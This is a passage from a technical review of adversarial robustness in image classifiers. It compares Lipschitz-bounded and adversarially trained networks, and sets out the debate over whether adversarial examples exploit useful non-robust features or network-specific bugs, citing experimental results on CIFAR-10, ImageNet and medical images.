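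Yang and colleagues compared the local slope and robust accuracy of neural networks trained with different methods. To measure slope, they searched within ε of each test image for the perturbed image with the largest ratio of score change (summed over all classes) to perturbation size, then averaged these ratios over the test images. They estimated robust accuracy with ten steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that repeats small gradient steps while staying within ε of the original image. Both searches can miss the worst case, so the measured slopes are lower bounds and the robust accuracies are upper bounds.

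The methods differ in what they add to ordinary training. Gradient regularisation penalises the slope of the loss at each training image. Locally linear regularisation penalises curvature of the loss within ε of the image. Robust self-training combines the loss of adversarial training with the loss on clean images. TRADES, the most direct attempt to lower the local slope, penalises, with weight β, the difference between the network's outputs at an image and at its worst perturbed version. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Each generalisation gap is the accuracy on training images minus the accuracy on test images, in percentage points.

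| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Measured local slope | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 426 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 95 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 29 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| Robust self-training (λ = 2) | 83.9 | 41.8 | 24 | 15.9 | 43.5 |
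| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

Flatter networks were generally more robust. The clearest evidence is in the three TRADES rows, which differ only in β, the weight of the smoothness penalty. Raising β from 1 to 6 halved the measured slope and raised robust accuracy by five points, while clean accuracy barely changed.

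The link between slope and robustness is less clear when different methods are compared. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation reached a slope of 29, almost the same as TRADES with β = 1, but had half the robust accuracy. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' statement that adversarial training, robust self-training and TRADES give much smoother classifiers than gradient regularisation does. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 had more than twice the slope of gradient regularisation (2,145 against 887) and was still more robust (80% against 62%). A plausible reason is that robustness depends on the ratio of margin to slope, and the measurement covers only the slope. More smoothing can also reduce robustness. On MNIST, with the smaller of two networks, raising β from 3 to 6 cut the slope from 7.8 to 2.9, but robust accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.7%.

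The gaps between robust accuracy on training and test images bear on whether smooth classifiers can be learned. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of the test images. Training therefore found a function that was correct and fairly stable around nearly all the training images, so a lack of capacity was not the main obstacle on those images. Yang and colleagues interpret the failure to extend this robustness to new images as a weakness of current training methods, but it would be equally expected if the 50,000 training images contained too little information to determine a robust classifier.

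To test their interpretation, they added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training and usually helps a network generalise. On SVHN, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 54% to 62% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.0%, and halved its slope. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 33 points to 8. An ordinary network with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, less than three points above the TRADES network. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the best clean accuracy of a TRADES network only from 85.6% to 86.4%, still more than seven points below ordinary training. It also slightly lowered the robust accuracy of adversarial training and robust self-training on CIFAR-10, and raised their slopes.

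These experiments show that local smoothness and robustness are correlated under several kinds of training. But most of the methods train on perturbed images, so the gains in robustness are compatible with both views. These methods also limit the slope only near the data. In the earlier version of their work, Yang and colleagues say a global Lipschitz constraint seems too severe, because globally constrained networks either could not fit the data accurately or were hard to optimise.

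### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tested a global constraint on modern image classifiers in *Parseval Networks*. They started from the fact that an attack can raise the average loss by at most λ·L·ε, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss (at most √2 for cross-entropy in ℓ2), and ε is the maximum size of the perturbation. Since L can grow exponentially with depth, they aimed to keep every hidden layer's constant at 1 or below.

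After each ordinary training step, they adjusted the weights with the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This update keeps the directions in which W stretches its input and changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. (This β is a small step size, 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, unrelated to the β in TRADES.) Cisse and colleagues also changed the residual layers. An ordinary residual layer adds its input to the output of a block of layers, so it can double a change even if the block has constant 1. They replaced the sum with a weighted average. After training, the singular values of the weight matrices were close to 1.

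On CIFAR-10, the Parseval network's clean accuracy was 96.3%, against 95.6% for an ordinary network. Cisse and colleagues attacked both with the fast gradient sign method. When the perturbation's length was 1% of the image's, the Parseval network's accuracy was 81.8% and the ordinary network's was 76.6%. On CIFAR-100, at the same perturbation size, the figures were 55.4% and 44.6%. At about 2.2%, the Parseval network's advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to two points (69.1% against 67.2%), while adversarial training without any Lipschitz constraint reached 84.9%.

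Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, judged that the constraint had made the networks "negligibly more resistant to attacks", because their accuracy fell at much the same rate as an ordinary network's. This is fair for the larger perturbations on CIFAR-10, but it understates the eleven-point gain on CIFAR-100. A bigger weakness of the results is that Cisse and colleagues attacked with a single gradient step, so the accuracies are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy. When Tsuzuku and colleagues later attacked a Parseval network on SVHN, it did slightly worse than a network with ordinary regularisation.

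Parseval training gave little robustness, but this would count against the sensitivity view only if the method had lowered the Lipschitz constant. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) points out that the method doesn't strictly enforce its bound, because it ignores batch normalisation. Cisse and colleagues also kept the ordinary loss, which doesn't require the margin to match any particular ε, so their experiment is a weak test of what a strictly enforced bound would do.

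Woods and colleagues tried to do better by penalising the whole network's sensitivity. Their CIFAR-10 network beat a naive guess until the root-mean-square perturbation reached about 0.07 per pixel value, compared with about 0.03 for an adversarially trained network. But their network's clean accuracy was 68.4%, against 90.9% for the adversarially trained one, and it was the more accurate of the two only for perturbations above about 0.013 (about 0.72 in ℓ2). They had also made several other changes, so the penalty isn't responsible for the whole difference.

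The type of penalty also matters. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) compared several ways of penalising the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Penalising its spectral norm gave the best results under two gradient-based attacks on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. No method was clearly best across all datasets and attacks, and every penalty except weight decay did best in at least one case.

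### Two networks of equal accuracy

A cleaner comparison would match two networks on clean accuracy and vary only the Lipschitz constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues came close to this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), comparing two small, fully connected CIFAR-10 networks. Both had a clean accuracy of about 45%, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8, about 500 times larger. They attacked both networks on 2,000 test images with ℓ2 perturbations of increasing size. The network with the lower bound was more accurate at the larger sizes, and its average probability for the correct class started lower but declined more slowly.

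These bounds use the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, so they aren't directly comparable with the ℓ2 constants of 1-Lipschitz networks. For a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, multiplying the bounds by √(10/3,072), or about 0.057, gives ℓ2 constants of at most about 0.87 and 435.

The two networks support the premise that a lower slope goes with lower vulnerability, and show that networks can be equally accurate at very different bounds. But the bounds are products of layer norms, so the actual slopes probably differ by less than a factor of 500. The networks were also trained with different optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. Newhouse and colleagues trained the constrained network with Muon, whose updates have a limited spectral norm, and capped the largest singular values after each step. They trained the other with the more common AdamW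 and weight decay. Both networks also mislabelled more than half of the clean images. A bound that doesn't reduce accuracy for networks that reach 45% may still reduce it a great deal for ordinary convolutional networks, which reach 94%, if the additional accuracy depends on patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

Newhouse and colleagues found such a drop in accuracy when they bounded transformers trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To make a bound possible, they rescaled the attention layers, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average and removed the normalisation layers. On the works of Shakespeare, a small transformer with a bound below 2 reached a lower loss than a published baseline, although they warn that the baseline may not be well tuned. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2%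 of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text.

The 10²⁶⁴ figure comes from multiplying worst cases through the layers, as the 790,000 for AlexNet did, so it doesn't mean that accurate text prediction requires a slope that steep. The network seems to operate far from those worst cases. In one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, against 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. The transformer with a bound of 10 has a meaningful guarantee but lost nearly half of the baseline's accuracy, and the one that matched the baseline has a bound too large to certify anything. The paper tested attacks on its small image classifiers, not on the transformers, so the transformer results show how much a bound reduces accuracy but not how much it improves robustness.

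## The argument that sensitivity follows from the features learned

Patterns in the pictures could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different pictures, which the compounding of layers couldn't. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. Separately trained networks will therefore tend to find the same faint patterns, and an attacker who alters one of those patterns can fool all the networks.

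If this is right, a high Lipschitz constant results from learning to label the pictures accurately, and bounding it should lower clean accuracy.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The exact definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to a picture, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

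E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each picture:

E[min y · f(x + perturbation)] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can perturb the pictures so that, on average, it points to the wrong label. Whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations the attacker may use, so a feature can be robust to perturbations of size up to ε = 0.1 and non-robust at ε = 1. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" models a classifier as a weighted sum of features whose sign gives the predicted label. Ordinary training raises the weight of any useful feature, because its loss contains no term for robustness.

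The definition of a non-robust feature also covers features whose fragile part carries no information about the label. Suppose that r is a robust feature and u is a pattern that is unrelated to the label but that a tiny perturbation can change greatly. Their sum, r + u, is useful because of r and non-robust because of u. A network that relied on r + u would be easy to fool, but it could drop u and become robust without losing any accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues credit this observation to Gabriel Goh and accept that their definition allows such cases. The feature view therefore needs evidence that the fragile part of what networks use carries information about the label. If that part carries none, the sensitivity view is right that the steepness is unnecessary.

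### Why a faint feature needs a steep slope

Suppose that two classes differ only along one direction, in which every picture of one class sits at +δ and every picture of the other at −δ. (Here δ is the size of the signal, not of a perturbation.) A network gives a score of +m to the one class and −m to the other. For two pictures that are otherwise identical, the score changes by 2m over a distance of 2δ, so somewhere between them the slope is at least

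m / δ.

If δ is 0.05 and the scores are ±5, the slope is at least 100. Smaller scores would allow a gentler slope, but the ratio of slope to score would still be at least 1/δ, and that ratio determines how much an attacker has to change a picture. The boundary lies between the two pictures, so at least one of them is within δ of it.

As the cat pattern example showed, a 1-Lipschitz network can't certify a radius of 36/255 using only a pattern that a perturbation of size 0.1 reverses. The same holds for any Lipschitz constant L. If a feature has the values ±δ in the two classes, the margin it provides is at most √2 · L · δ, and certifying a radius ε requires a margin of more than √2 · L · ε. L cancels out, so no network can certify ε using only a feature whose δ is smaller than ε.

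A faint feature can still predict the label well. How well a direction predicts the label depends on the size of its signal relative to the noise, while how easily an attacker can reverse it depends on the size of its signal relative to ε. Ilyas and colleagues analysed this for two classes of normally distributed points with opposite averages and the same spread. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its average divided by its variance. If direction A has averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and direction B has averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights are 1 for A and 40 for B.

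| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Distance from class average to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A only | 84% | 79% | 1 |
| Uses A and B with the best weights | 98.7% | 9% | 0.125 |

The first classifier has a slope of 1, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. The second has a slope of 40, and more data or better training would not reduce that slope, because the classifier is already the most accurate one possible. In the same setting, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against worst-case perturbations leaves the learned averages unchanged but inflates the learned variances, as if every direction were noisier than it is. The inflation has the most effect on directions like B, where the real noise is small, so the classifier gives them much less weight.

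### One strong feature and many weak ones

A network may also combine thousands of features that are each almost useless on their own. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a problem with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of examples and its opposite in the rest. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

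With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label in 51% of examples. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a mean three standard deviations from zero, so it has the right sign in 99.9% of examples. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who may change each value by 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature from its mean for the right class to its mean for the wrong one. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign in 99.9% of examples. The strong feature barely changes, because 0.06 is small compared with 1. A classifier that relies on the weak features has to change its score from +1 to −1 when they all move by 0.06, which takes a slope of about 33 in ℓ∞. A classifier that uses the strong feature can make the same change in score with a slope of 1.

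Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this problem that mislabels a share e of unperturbed examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. The 19 comes from comparing two groups of examples that look identical. If an attacker shifts the weak features of an example with label +1 whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an unperturbed example with label −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same label, so it is right about only one of them. The attacked examples make up 95% of their class and the unperturbed ones only 5% of theirs, so a classifier can gain up to 19 times as much robust accuracy as it loses in clean accuracy.

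They also proved that the training method determines which feature a linear classifier uses. When η is at least 4/√d, ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Training on worst-case perturbations gives 95% for both.

Yang and colleagues criticised this construction because its classes overlap, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust on it. The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist. The model therefore explains why ordinary training would lead a network to rely on fragile features, but it can't show that a smooth classifier for photographs must be less accurate.

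### A smooth rule that no one can learn

This objection doesn't apply to the problem Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. The classes are far apart and a perfect robust classifier exists, but no learning method can find it from the available data.

For a training set of 50,000 examples, their recipe gives each example 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, so they place the example at one of 2²², or about 4.2 million, corners of a hypercube. A rule φ, set by one fair coin toss per corner, labels each corner +1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number δ. A classifier can find the label either by checking the sign of the last coordinate or by looking up the corner in φ.

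A classifier can be both robust and perfectly accurate if it rounds each of the 22 large coordinates to the nearer of +1 and −1 and looks up the result in φ. No perturbation shorter than 1 can change the sign of a large coordinate, so none can change the answer. Any two examples with different labels are at least 2 apart, so by the argument of Yang and colleagues, a function with a small slope can label every example correctly with a robust radius of 1.

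An accurate classifier is also trivial to learn, because the sign of the last coordinate is always right.

An attacker who can change each example by up to δ can set the last coordinate to zero, which leaves only the corner. A learner can infer a corner's label only if that corner appeared in its training data, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the corners. φ labels the other corners at random, independently of the training labels, so the learner gets half of them right on average. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6% on average over the possible rules, whatever algorithm it uses. Prach and Lampert prove more generally that, for a training set of any size n, log₂ n + 7 coordinates (rounded up) are enough to keep average robust accuracy below 51%.

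The effect of a 1-Lipschitz bound depends on whether the loss requires a margin. A network whose score is the last coordinate has a slope of 1 and labels every example correctly, so the bound alone doesn't reduce accuracy. But that network's scores are only ±δ, so if the loss requires enough margin to certify a radius larger than δ, a network has to get that margin from the corners. It can memorise the corners in its training set, which gives it perfect certificates there, but its certified robust accuracy on new examples is about half.

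The theorem strengthens the objection that a smooth classifier can exist without being learnable. With shuffled CIFAR-10 labels, nobody could learn an accurate classifier. In the hypercube problem, an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but it is steep, and no other rule a learner could find works on new examples.

This applies to photographs to the extent that their robust features resemble a coin toss at every corner. Random labels are the worst case, because the label of one corner gives no information about the labels of its neighbours. Real classes have more structure. Someone who has seen many cats can recognise a cat with slightly different ears, and Prach and Lampert cite human vision as proof that images can be classified both robustly and accurately. They therefore looked for signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10.

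### Faint directions in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert used principal components to find faint directions. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the space of pictures, ordered so that the first captures as much of the variation between pictures as possible, the second as much as possible of what remains, and so on. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them. The leading components mostly describe broad patches of light and colour, and the last ones describe fine detail. They kept only some of each picture's components, trained an ordinary convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz one on the result, and tested both on test pictures reduced in the same way.

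| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified robust accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The ordinary network reached 85% accuracy on directions that hold only 2% of the variance. On the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, it reached 39%, about four times chance. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified robust accuracy on components 513 to 3,072 was 9%, about what a classifier that always gives the same label would get.

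The last row resembles the hypercube problem. Pictures differ greatly in the 16 strongest components, and a 1-Lipschitz network can fit the training pictures robustly from these alone, but what it learns generalizes poorly to new pictures. The faint components generalize well but don't support a margin. With both sets, the ordinary network reached 86% and the 1-Lipschitz network only 35%.

Those two figures come from different networks and use different measures, so the gap of 51 points overstates the effect of the faint components. Even on complete pictures the gap is 32 points. It is fairer to compare how much each network loses when the middle components, 17 to 512, are missing. The ordinary network loses 8 points and the 1-Lipschitz one loses 27. The faint components can replace the middle ones only for a network that doesn't need a margin.

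The second row limits how much these faint directions can explain. With only the first 512 components, the ordinary network still reached 91%, three points below its accuracy on complete pictures, so it can be accurate without the faint directions. The 1-Lipschitz network reached 61% on the same components, so the gap between the two networks was 30 points without the faint directions and 32 with them. Either the stronger components contain fragile patterns that a measure of variance in straight-line directions would miss, or most of the gap has another source.

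Variance is also only a rough measure of how faint a feature is. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so 2% of the variance still puts a typical picture at a distance of about 2 from the average in those directions, many times the radius of 36/255. Variation that large could in principle support certified predictions, but the part that separates the classes must be much smaller, or the network would have learned a margin.

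### Removing non-robust features from the training pictures

To train an ordinary network on pictures without useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first had to remove those features. Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so they used another network to identify the ones to keep. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5, and treated the values in its last hidden layer as the robust features.

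For each training picture x, they picked another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps until it produced activations similar to x's in the filter network's last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted picture the label of x. Because the starting picture was random, anything left of it had no relation to this label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

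| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Filtering the training images through the adversarially trained network raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%, although the new network had no bound on its Lipschitz constant and saw no adversarial examples in training. Filtering alone did not have this effect in the control. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps lowered the robust accuracy by no more than two points. Since the training procedure was the same in the first and third rows, the difference in robustness must come from the training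 images.

The new network's robustness may not come only from the missing non-robust features. The filter network was itself trained to be stable, and pictures built to match its responses might pass on some of that stability in another way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a resemblance to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. They got the same results when the new network's architecture differed from the filter's, so the pictures don't simply encode the filter's weights. They did not measure slopes, so the experiment supports the link from features to vulnerability more directly than the link from features to steepness.

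The method also assumes that an adversarially trained network uses few non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) offers a hypothesis for why this would be so in a simplified setting, where networks learn to reconstruct their own inputs. Under this hypothesis, each feature that an attack flips adds to the training loss, and non-robust features also interfere more with the other features the network stores, so dropping them is the easiest way to lower the loss.

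Robustness improved about half as much as it did with adversarial training, partly because the filtered pictures differ from real ones. At ε = 0.25 the new network's accuracy was 77% on the filtered training pictures, 62% on test pictures filtered in the same way and 48% on the original test set. Filtering also lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The same mismatch probably explains some of that drop, since the filter network itself lost fewer than five points.

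### Learning from adversarial examples with the wrong labels

Goh's example, r + u, does not show whether the fragile part of a feature carries any information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on pictures in which only the fragile part matched the label. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a target class, perturbed the picture by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 so that an ordinary network classified it as the target, and gave it the target label. A picture that anyone would still recognize as a cat might now have the label "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

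If the perturbations had exploited an accident of the original network, the new network would have learned that accident, which is useless for recognising real cats. Its accuracy would have been about 10%, the level of chance.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
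| Perturbed pictures, target class always the next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Training on either kind of perturbed picture gave accuracy far above chance. In the random version, some of that accuracy might have come from perturbations that slightly strengthened robust features of the target class, and Goh found that a network can gain a small amount of accuracy this way. The next-in-the-list version rules out this explanation. Every cat there is labelled "deer", so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call cats deer and do worse than chance on the real test set. Instead, the network labelled 43.7% of test pictures correctly and gave only 16.2% the next label in the list.

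The result reversed when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. The new network labelled 5.8% of test pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the label after the correct one in the list. Because the perturbations contained no useful fragile patterns, it learned from the shapes.

So small perturbations do contain information that helps to label unperturbed pictures, which the r + u example would not produce. A network that gives up these patterns to become smoother loses useful information. The experiment is less informative about how much it loses at 36/255, the radius that matters for most certified networks. The perturbations could be up to 0.5 long, more than three times that radius, so some of the features they altered might survive a perturbation of 36/255, and a network certified at that radius could still use them.

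Ilyas and colleagues also used the mislabelled pictures to study why adversarial examples transfer. They trained five architectures on the version labelled with the next class in the list, which they had built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these pictures were also fooled more often, after ordinary training, by adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but this pattern is expected if perturbations transfer between networks that use the same features.

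They show experimentally that altering useful features is one way to make an adversarial example, and they state that there may be others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats adversarial bugs, which work without any predictive feature, as a separate category.

### Medical images and changes in image quality

The fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which consist of everyday photographs, might be a peculiarity of how people collected the images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random target classes on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They allowed perturbations of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and measured balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally regardless of size.

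Networks trained only on the mislabelled adversarial examples did far better than chance on all five datasets. They reached 59% on the tissue slides, against 11% for guessing, and 82% on the chest X-rays, against 50%. Mouton and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES, which discourages the use of non-robust features, and these were 2 to 12 points less accurate than ordinary networks on unperturbed images. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on the retinal scans. Under a strong attack, the TRADES networks were still 57% to 74% accurate, while ordinary networks had almost no accuracy.

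The ranking reversed when Mouton and colleagues tested the same networks on images with changes in contrast, blur, noise and compression that no attacker had chosen. The TRADES network did better than the ordinary network on every set except the chest X-rays. On the tissue slides, its balanced accuracy was 45.8%, compared with the ordinary network's 24.9%. On the retinal scans, the figures were 60.9% and 27.7%.

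This complicates the claim that bounding sensitivity discards useful information. A feature's usefulness is defined relative to one distribution of images. A pattern that predicts the label only when every image has the same sharpness and compression is useful by that definition, but it may not help a hospital with a different scanner. A smoother network could be more accurate there even if nobody attacks it. Mouton and colleagues caution that they used artificial corruptions rather than images from other hospitals, and that training on corrupted images might narrow the difference. They also tested only one type of network, on images of 32 × 32 pixels.

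### Fragile features that mislead on ordinary photographs

Non-robust features can also cause a network to misclassify unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to compare an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at ε = 1 in ℓ2. The ordinary network was more accurate overall (76.2% against 70.4%), but the adversarially trained network correctly classified 2,140 images (4.3%) that the ordinary one got wrong. Across the six pairs of networks in the paper's main comparison, which covered three architectures and two norms, this share ranged from 4.3% to 5.0%.

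Zhang and colleagues call the patterns behind these errors natural jammers. To test whether fine detail caused the errors, they filtered it out of the images, keeping only the lower spatial frequencies. The ordinary network then labelled up to 31.8% of the 2,140 images correctly. On the images that only the ordinary network had labelled correctly, stronger filtering cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. On images that both networks had labelled correctly, its accuracy was 85.1% after milder filtering.

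Part of this contrast comes from how they chose the images. The ordinary network was already wrong on all 2,140 of them, so no change to the images could lower its accuracy, and any two networks will disagree on some images for reasons unrelated to fine detail. The other tests suggest that the explanation is more complicated than a misleading texture. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a jammed image onto another photograph, the network gave the new image the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the jammed group, but others took their place and the group stayed nearly the same size. Fine detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of the image. The features in the experiment with wrong labels were different, because a new network could learn them from one set of pictures and apply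 them to others.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks adversarially trained at different radii, so it also gives a rough indication of the gains and losses from giving up non-robust features. The ordinary ResNet-50 is the same in every row.

| Radius in adversarial training (ℓ2) | Only the adversarially trained network is right | Only the ordinary network is right | Clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network |
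|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 7.6% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 10.0% | 70.4% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 16.9% | 62.8% |

At ε = 0.5, the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was three points lower than the ordinary network's, and it gained more than half as many correctly classified images as it lost. At ε = 3, its accuracy was more than 13 points lower, and it lost almost five times as many images as it gained. Adversarial training changes more than the features a network uses, so these figures don't measure exactly how much accuracy a Lipschitz bound would remove. But they fit the slope calculation, in which a larger ε rules out more features.

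## Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

The experiment with mislabelled pictures showed that the perturbations an ordinary attack finds contain information about the label, but it left open whether all adversarial perturbations do. If some exploit only chance properties of one network's weights, then part of that network's sensitivity doesn't help it label pictures, and a Lipschitz bound could remove that part without lowering clean accuracy.

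### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, deliberately built perturbations that use no predictive feature. An ordinary attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane follows the gradient of the network's loss for "plane". This may make the picture bluer, and blue is a useful clue because planes usually appear against a blue sky. To keep such clues out, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and added their average loss on the correct label, "dog", to the attack's loss. The attack then favours perturbations that fool the original network while the other ten still classify the image as a dog.

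At ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞, this attack fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary attack (99.6%). Nakkiran then tested the same images on a separate, newly trained network. The ordinary perturbations produced the target label 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for his.

He also repeated the experiment in which every perturbed picture gets the next label in the list. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples labelled 23.7% of normal test pictures correctly. A network trained with his perturbations labelled 2.5% correctly and gave 75.9% the next label. It had learned from the visible shapes, as a network would if the perturbations contained nothing useful.

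This test may be flawed because the extra loss term rewards perturbations that make the picture look more like its original class to the other ten networks, which might mask a signal for the target class rather than avoid one. Using random target labels reduces this concern, because the original class is then unrelated to the assigned label and can't mislead the new network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that, with random labels, a network trained on the non-transferring examples reached 11.3% accuracy on normal test pictures, close to chance, compared with 62.0% for one trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

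Nakkiran's other example uses data with no fragile pattern. Every picture is all white (+1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel value, and 10% of the pictures have the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell white from black under any perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training pictures, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost all test pictures.

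Nakkiran's intuition is that fitting the wrong labels requires a high Lipschitz constant, and the distances between the pictures support this. Two white pictures differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, while a white and a black one differ by at least 1.8 in every pixel. To give two white pictures opposite labels with a given margin, the network needs a slope at least nine times as steep as it needs to separate white from black with the same margin, and it needs the extra steepness only to fit the wrong labels.

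Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases and accepted these results. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they say that fixing the bugs won't end the vulnerability, because attackers can still reverse useful features. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and don't teach a new network anything, which they would expect if useful features explain why other perturbations transfer.

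Two other replies questioned how much the original experiment showed. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of the random-label version's 88% accuracy to leaked robust features. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. He concluded that Ilyas and colleagues had found a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this is feature learning too. If a model calls a horse on grass a "frog" because of the green background, a network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

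### Measuring the mixture

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* measures this by how much a perturbation affects other networks. For each attacked ResNet50, the researchers trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. They averaged the four networks' class probabilities for the original picture, did the same for the perturbed picture, and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages. They then divided by the typical distance for two unperturbed pictures with the two labels in question.

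A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' answers as much as replacing the cat with a real dog would have. A score near 0 means it barely changed them, so the researchers classify the example as an adversarial bug.

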